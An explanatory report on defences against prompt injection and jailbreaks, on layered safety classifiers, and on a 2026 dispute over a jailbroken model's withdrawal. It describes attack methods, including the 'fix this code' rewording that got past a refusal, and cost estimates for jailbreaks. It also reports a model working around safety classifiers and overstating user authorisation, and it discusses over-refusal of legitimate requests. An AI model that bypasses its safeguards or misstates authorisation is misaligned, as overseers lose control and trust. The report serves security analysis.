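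Much of ToolFence's protection comes from its check on inputs. On the ASB benchmark, attacks succeeded in 45.4% of cases against an undefended agent built on Llama 3.3 70B. ToolFence reduced this to 5.1%, but the rate rose to 24.0% when Li and colleagues removed the check. Removing the option to add permissions barely changed security, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

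No theorem covers the whole ToolFence system. Its software reliably blocks any payment that doesn't match a permission, but language models write the permissions and decide whether to add more. On AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over many records, attacks on the Qwen3-max agent succeeded in 76.3% of cases without a defence and still in 29.4% with ToolFence. Some of these attacks made a harmful action look necessary for the job, so the reviewing model granted too broad a permission.

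PACE makes two checks just before each tool call. One traces whether secrets or untrusted text could influence a dangerous call, and blocks the call if so. The other compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised. If both checks accept a call, and the tool descriptions capture every relevant flow of data, a theorem guarantees that no secret can reach an unsafe effect through that call. This guarantee doesn't cover secrets the model has paraphrased or hidden effects inside a tool, and PACE's theorems don't cover the version its designers tested.

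All the experiments used a looser version of PACE, which can allow a call that the first check blocked if the second approves it. In the designers' own tests on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, the first check alone cut the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. Adding the second check, which could restore blocked calls, raised it to 65.2%. The version with the full guarantee can't restore those calls, so it would probably be far less useful.

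The looser version still did well against attackers who could adapt. An automated search found working attacks on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none of the 30 with PACE. With so few targets, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. Every target also fell outside what the user had authorised, where PACE should be strongest.

### Who writes the rules?

Each of these systems can only enforce the rules it has. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write policies and keep them up to date. Willison finds this worrying, and says that after two decades in software security he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system for Amazon's cloud services.

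The rules are hard to write because the same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. According to Siu and colleagues, a complete check would have to establish that the user authorised the goal, that the action serves it, that the instruction came from someone entitled to give it, and that the data may go where the action sends it. Their definitions assume a perfect way to identify which text caused the model to act, though the researchers accept that none may exist.

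ToolFence and PACE spare users some of this work by deriving permissions from each request, but someone still has to describe the tools. PACE refuses any call that its descriptions don't cover, and its designers prepared policies and descriptions for each benchmark before the final tests. A company with hundreds of tools would have to prepare these too, and revise its descriptions whenever a supplier changed a tool.

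Rules about sources and recipients also can't verify that the content is true. In the example with Bob, an attacker could change only the name of the document, so that the agent sends him an old draft of a contract. Bob is allowed to read the draft, so every check passes.

ToolFence failed in a similar way. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number came from the user, it was an approved value, and software that checks only where a value came from would accept it. A bank that confirms the name on an account might catch the mistake, but only because it has information the agent lacks.

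### Tasks nobody can plan in advance

The designs that plan first work best when the user's request contains enough information to make a plan, but requests for many useful tasks don't. For example, a user may ask an agent to log in to a website, which then emails a one-time code with instructions to enter it on another page. The agent can't finish the task unless it follows those instructions, which didn't come from the user.

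The AgentDyn benchmark concentrates on tasks like this, in which the agent must change its plan as it learns more. In the PACE team's tests, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with two of the models and 3.75% with the third, while undefended agents completed between 63% and 75%. PACE lowered the completion rate by less than three percentage points on the full benchmark, but on a smaller sample used to compare its parts, it cut the rate from 66.7% to 33.3%. The effect of PACE on task completion therefore depends heavily on which tasks people give the agent.

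A developer can avoid these losses by granting wider permissions, but a deceived or misguided agent can then do more harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

In June 2025, a group of researchers that included some of CaMeL's designers similarly thought it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while agents and their defences rely on current language models (reprinted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025). They recommended building more specialised agents, which are less flexible but more resistant to prompt injection. An airline's booking agent, for example, needs only a few tools,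 so its developer can write a careful policy for each.

### When the person in charge is the weak point

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, most of these designs ask the user. But people who are asked too often get used to saying yes. ToolFence cites a March 2026 Anthropic report which found that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. For this reason, it has a model review missing permissions instead. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email when he was jet-lagged.

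Better approval requests can help. Dongol's results support showing the user the exact message and recipient rather than asking for general permission to send email. This stops an injected message from using approval meant for another message, but it doesn't help if the user approves an attacker's address without reading it. Asking only when money, private data or an unfamiliar recipient is involved would give users fewer requests to read, but the company would need good rules for deciding which actions are harmless.

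None of these limits stops a user who is the attacker. CaMeL makes its plan from the user's request, and ToolFence and PACE treat that request as the source of authority. If a user asks for help breaking into a company's network, these systems will protect that task from interference by anyone else. Chinaei explicitly excludes malicious users from its scope, and Dongol assumes that the attacker can't influence the plan.

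A company can still use tool limits to prevent misuse by its own users if it sets the limits itself. In 2023, OpenAI ran ChatGPT's code without an internet connection so that nobody could use the code runner to attack a website directly. The limit applied whatever the user asked for, though a user could still copy the code and run it elsewhere.

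## How much can layered safeguards raise the cost of misuse?

Limits on a model's tools mostly protect its users from third parties. To deter misuse by its own users, a company has to make it slow, expensive and easy to notice. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it tries to do this with Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards.

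### What happens to a suspicious request

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests but doesn't rely on refusals alone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a probe reads the model's internal activity and screens all traffic for signs of a cyberattack. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, which takes the probe's verdict into account when deciding whether to block the conversation.

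To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most. It then added attacks written by automated red-teamers, which are programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. It focused mostly on long agent tasks, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

Most Anthropic products pass blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an innocent user still gets an answer, but an attacker gets much less capable help. In one test, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

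Screening in two stages saves computing power because the compute-intensive classifier processes only a small part of the traffic. It also reduces false alarms. If the probe flags 5% of harmless requests and the classifier wrongly confirms 2% of those, the system blocks only one harmless request in a thousand. But a harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. If the probe misses 1% of harmful requests and the classifier lets through 5% of the rest, about 6% get past (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), more than either would miss alone.

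Anthropic also ran the safeguards on 410 attempts at a benchmark of explicit requests for exploits. The safeguards flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns. An agent can therefore do some of the work before the safeguards flag it, even when the request is explicit.

Other layers work after the model has answered. Anthropic requires Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, which gives it time to look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Researchers can report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch for important reports around the clock.

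### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories. The table shows how it meant Fable 5's classifiers to treat each one in mid-2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it; writing exploits; finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known defenders |
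| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; fixing known flaws; installing updates; analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests, and accepts that it will also block some benign ones, because a classifier can't judge every request correctly. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

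Widening a classifier's margin can block many more harmless requests. A hypothetical service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, its classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. With a wide margin, it catches 99 and blocks 2%, or about 20,000. The wide margin stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 19,000 more harmless ones. That tradeoff isn't worthwhile if the harm is a prank, but it may be if the harm is an attack on a hospital.

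The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful, because a disguise that works only slightly on the classifier gives the attacker only a minor jailbreak. Anthropic considers the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June a minor one. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

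Anthropic modelled this system on its constitutional classifiers. The constitution here is a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the classifiers learn from these. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that outside red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to be practical.

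Anthropic then tested a more usable version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were on a different version, so these results don't show that one system was both that robust and that usable. When Anthropic invited the public to attack an updated version in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge within days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

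The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), introduced the two-stage screening that Fable 5 uses. The system also judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Screening in stages took a fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak.

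Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours attacking it in a bounty programme and didn't find a universal jailbreak. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Many hours of failed attempts are good evidence that a jailbreak is hard to find, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on who the attackers are.

### How long does an expert need?

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was taking longer for some models and some kinds of harm. For biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the leader of AISI's red team, says it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

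Davies also found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. The improvement came from work on safeguards, so a company can't expect to get it just by making a model more intelligent.

The steep rise didn't continue in later results. In spring 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

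The security company Penligent reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. These results show that several hours of expert work could still be enough to find a universal jailbreak in 2026. Because they concern cybersecurity and the 40-fold rise was in biology, they don't show that safeguards got worse.

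*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost to an attacker of finding a universal attack. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Before making the estimates, it used a program to recombine known jailbreak techniques into a vast range of attacks and run several hundred thousand prompts against four models.

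FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every field tested, for xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58, and an attack that worked for cybersecurity alone for $24. It found a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000. Many of the defences that the weaker models lack are publicly known, so the companies that make those models could copy them.

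GPT-5.6 looks much stronger in FAR.AI's tests than in AISI's, perhaps because OpenAI had fixed the attacks AISI reported. The attackers also differed. FAR.AI's headline figures are for a low-effort attacker who relies on its program, and it found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks for some models by about ten. The $14,000 is the price of an automated search. A skilled person might do the job for less, since seven hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour costs $1,400.

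### Where Fable 5 still gives way

Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and the current version adds Fable 5.1. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks without help from a human expert. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

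| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, in which the attacking model tries several prompts and refines the best | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as simple codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The first two rows give the attack success rate per request. The third gives it per attempt, because Franco tried six disguises on each request.

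Fixed disguises hardly work any more. But the newest model, Fable 5.1, was far easier to persuade than the one before it, with the success rate rising from 0.42% to 7.63%. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

Fable 5's results were best in cybersecurity, where Anthropic had concentrated its classifiers. Across the search and persuasion attacks combined, 0.28% succeeded, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. For misinformation, 21.7% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, the highest rate of the three models. A company can therefore make misuse much harder in the subjects it chooses to defend while leaving it fairly easy in others.

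Fable 5 also did well partly because it gave any answer to only 56.1% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. When the models did answer, the search attack succeeded at similar rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Classifier blocks may account for some of the unanswered attempts, but Franco didn't separate blocks from the model's own refusals. The study also didn't model a company's output filters or monitoring, which would make successful attacks rarer in practice.

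About half of the successful searches against Fable 5 worked at the first step. Monitoring that flags only long runs of failures would miss these. But cost does matter to attackers. Franco gave up on another kind of attack against Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive.

Better automated attacks could make misuse easier again. In February 2026, AISI published a technique called boundary point jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The only feedback it needs is whether the classifier flagged each attempt. The search triggers many flags, so a company is much more likely to notice it by reviewing an account's whole history than by filtering one exchange at a time.

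### Attempts and accounts

Even with only a 0.1% chance per attempt, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts succeeds 63% of the time. Closing accounts changes the calculation. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the chance that a failed attempt ends the account, one account succeeds before it closes with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 0.1% and q at 20%, this is about 0.5%. The average account lasts five attempts, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts gets about 5,000 attempts and has a 99.3% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

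Account bans therefore don't make success impossible, but they force the attacker to use up accounts as well as attempts. On average, one success takes about 200 accounts. That comes to about $1,000 at $5 per account, or $20,000 if an identity check raises the cost of an account to $100. The expected number of accounts is roughly q/p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the chance that a failure leads to a ban, so a company can double it by halving p or doubling q.

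A company can't freely raise q, the share of blocked requests that lead to a ban, because classifiers also block harmless requests. If one block in five led to a ban, a programmer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month, 0.05% of which are wrongly blocked, would have about a 10% chance of losing the account each month. The company therefore has to look for a pattern of suspicious requests before it bans an account, which gives attackers more attempts.

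In practice, attempts aren't equally likely to succeed. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studied what happens when an attacker makes many random variations of a harmful request. Each request has its own average chance of success, p, so the attack success rate per request after N variations is roughly

1 − (the average of e^(−Np) over all requests)

Earlier researchers had found that failures decline with N along a curve called a power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p instead follows a bell curve, so the decline has no single fixed rate. With its five parameters fitted to results for up to 100 variations, the model predicted the results for up to 10,000.

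How much requests vary in difficulty strongly affects how often repeated attempts fail. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted values imply that each variation of a typical request has a 1.2% chance of success. If all requests were like that, 1,000 variations would fail on only about one request in 200,000. With the spread in difficulty that Biroli measured, they fail on about 7%. An attacker who needs one particular answer may therefore need a hard one, while an attacker who would accept any of a hundred harmful answers can take the easy ones.

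Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most experiments added random noise inside the model, which an outsider can't do to a commercial one. The theory also doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal, as Franco's did. Such attackers may need far fewer attempts.

### When layers fail together

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only one attack in a thousand (0.1³) if they failed independently. Suppose instead that 2% of attacks use a disguise that none of the three safeguards recognises. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 8.2% of the other attacks. The share that gets past all three is

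0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

The safeguards miss about 20 times as many attempts as we would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would lower the share missed only to about 2.00%. An attacker who discovers the disguise that exploits this blind spot can use it every time, and the safeguards will miss nearly all of that attacker's attempts.

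Safeguards layered around a language model can fail together. A probe reads the internal activity of the model it protects, so it may also miss a request that the model mistakes for ordinary work. A company may train its classifiers and its model's refusals on attacks from the same red-teamers, in which case both may miss a trick that the red-teamers overlooked. But a probe can sometimes catch a coded request that a text filter would miss, so layers that rely on different evidence protect better than several similar filters.

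The model itself can also weaken a layer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases inside the company in which Mythos 5.1, trying to finish its user's task, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and some related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. But an agent that works around safeguards to finish a task would be useful to a determined attacker.

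Banning accounts and reviewing stored conversations are less likely to share the classifiers' blind spots, because they use evidence from many requests over time. But they usually happen after the model has answered, so they work better against an attack that needs weeks of help than against one that needs a single answer.

### What legitimate users pay

Claude Fable 5's test scores show how much of the model's ability its safeguards block. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers struggled to evaluate the model at launch. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

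On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th, so Opus 4.8 had supplied correct answers to more than a third of the questions. Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most of the index's tests cover subjects that don't trigger the classifiers.

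Safeguards can also reduce performance on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. The agent passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The interrupted tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

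Storing users' data can also deter legitimate users. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions for 30 days. A hospital or law firm might similarly object to having its documents stored.

False alarms can fall quickly once a company works on them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that, to let people in other fields use the model sooner, the company launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. After these changes, biology questions switched users to a weaker model about 85% less often.

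This change helps patients who want help with their lab results much more than it helps professional biologists. Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional research in biology. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't publish how many more of them it misses than the old one.

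Fable 5.1, released in September, lets everyone search for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, despite choosing a wider safety margin. It defines a false positive here as a use that the classifier blocks but isn't intended to, so harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose may not count, even though blocking them hurts users just as much.

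### Models that run on the attacker's computer

All these layers depend on the company running the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves has no account to lose and sends no prompts to a company that could store them. They can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. Franco's attacking models were open-weight Qwen models that somebody had already altered in this way.

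Developers of open-weight models can still leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this was effective and selective for models that work with proteins, but that users might be able to undo its effect by training the model further.

An attacker therefore only needs to pay for the cheapest model that can do the job. If an open-weight model or Grok 4.5 is good enough, the attacker has no reason to spend $14,000 or more on a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Fable 5's safeguards have prevented nothing. Those safeguards matter for tasks that only the strongest models can do, and each such task stays beyond other models for a limited time. In mid-2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap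 had been six to ten months.

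## Should one jailbreak keep a model off the market?

If weaker models can already do what a jailbroken Fable 5 does, the jailbreak adds little danger. Anthropic made this argument to the US government in June 2026 but at first failed to persuade officials. After hearing of one reported bypass, they imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw the model worldwide.

### Three days on sale

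Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

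Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called again at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

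### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code containing flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused.

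They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 produced patches. The researchers took several manual steps to turn this output into scripts that tested whether the patches worked.

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same request to find weaknesses in someone else's program. The test scripts are also dual-use, because the natural way to check a patch is to try to trigger the flaw. This may be why Anthropic says, though Moussouris doesn't, that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how someone could exploit the flaw.

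### A national security threat or a day's work?

The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so we can only infer its reasoning from what officials told reporters. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

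Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so on this view a way past them is alarming even if the first people to use it got something minor. Officials also disliked Anthropic's response. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that there would have been no controls if the company, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated, had fixed it or paused access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the flaws as few, minor and already known, and says other public models could find them without any bypass. The company later tested this claim and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

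Moussouris disputes that the researchers bypassed anything. She argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals soon signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

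Some of this support is weaker than it looks. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose who saw the report. Moussouris says the company isn't paying her (The Atlantic, reprinted in Willison, 2026), but she also says the other experts hadn't read the report when they signed the letter. The best outside evidence comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

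Amazon's test also leaves open the most important question, which is whether the same three-word request would make Fable 5 repair a flaw that no weaker model could find. The researchers used flaws they already knew about, which let them check the model's answers but not test this. If it would, an attacker could use the request to reach the ability that made Mythos too dangerous to release. Anthropic designed its classifiers to block searches for such flaws, but comparing models on easy flaws can't confirm that the classifiers would have done so here. The officials' fear was therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the published accounts of the report don't confirm it.

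### If safeguards had to be unbreakable

A government that withdraws a model over one narrow bypass is in effect asking for safeguards that nobody can get past. Anthropic replied that no company can currently provide them, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. AISI's record supports the first claim. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although testers hadn't yet found one for Fable 5.

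The second part goes too far, because officials applied the standard only to models as capable as Mythos. Without contradicting itself, a government could keep the most capable models from the public until someone invents unbreakable safeguards, and leave weaker models on sale. The benefit would last only until other developers caught up, which Moussouris expected to take months. Meanwhile, defenders without special access would have to work with weaker tools.

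Moussouris had seen export controls go wrong before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added controls on "intrusion software" with wording so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or respond to break-ins. She helped negotiate exemptions for them, which took years. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. Encryption is an imperfect comparison because it mainly protects data, while a model that finds flaws also helps people who want to steal data. The Wassenaar case is closer because it also concerned knowledge that both attackers and defenders use.

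The controls soon affected other companies. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, starting with a preview for government-approved partners. One person described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

Politics makes it harder to draw a general standard from the case. The Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk that March, after a dispute about military uses of the company's models. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about the administration's motives. He wanted Congress to create a testing and approval process with clear rules.

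### The settlement

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

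Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information but not enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests, so the classifier kept almost nothing from an attacker targeting the code in Amazon's report. It is useful only if Fable 5 would find more flaws than Opus 4.8 in harder code, which Amazon's test did not settle.

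This precaution caused more false alarms for legitimate users during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that such tasks are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American companies to adopt oversensitive safeguards so that the government doesn't single them out. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports a minor false alarm, in which its author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and the classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

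Anthropic also promised to give designated government agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards. Its staff will help the agencies test them. The company will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard.

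Fable 5 could still be jailbroken after these changes, and the new classifier doesn't catch every use of even the one technique it targets. Whatever officials wanted on 12 June, by the end of the month they had settled for a repair of the reported bypass and an earlier look at future models.

Anthropic has since relaxed the restriction that Amazon's researchers got around. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets everyone search source code for flaws, so it should accept the kind of request that Fable 5 refused in June. The June restriction may still have been useful, because by September rival models had improved and defenders had had three more months to fix their software.

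### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute in June was partly about how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic published a draft scale soon afterwards, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four criteria:

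- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no fix in sight. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

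Suppose a researcher spends months developing a jailbreak that makes a model find serious flaws that otherwise only top experts could find. It works on only a few kinds of flaw and takes a long conversation with many retries. The researcher reports it privately, but someone later posts it online, and someone else turns it into a single prompt. In this example, every criterion runs from 0 to 4, the scale the draft uses for capability gain.

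| Criterion | Reported privately | Posted online | Reduced to one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 13 |

The jailbreak unlocks the same ability throughout, but its total more than doubles as more people become able to use it.

Amazon's technique needs no skill with language models beyond typing three words, which newspapers have printed, so it would score high on discoverability and fairly high on ease of weaponisation. The two sides were in effect arguing about its capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the gain is zero, so scoring stops there and the result is CJS-0. If the same request made Fable 5 reveal flaws that no other model could find, the gain could be as high as 4 and the total would be near the top of the scale.

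Adding the scores can hide important differences. The privately reported jailbreak in the example has a total of 6. A public trick that gives attackers only a slight advantage against a single flaw would also total 6, with scores of 1, 0, 1 and 4. A foreign intelligence service with months to spend on specialist work would much prefer the private jailbreak. Reviewers can raise the private jailbreak's level, but the draft leaves that to their judgement.

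Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its scale. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. It gave them a common language, but the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. One study found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and US federal policy has since dropped the scores as the basis for repair deadlines.

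The newsletter describes a similar gap in Anthropic's four criteria, which leave out what the jailbroken model can access. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. This omission is serious for models with tool access, and the model's maker can't fully correct it because the customer decides which tools to connect. Resilient Cyber doubts that most customers will do their own scoring.

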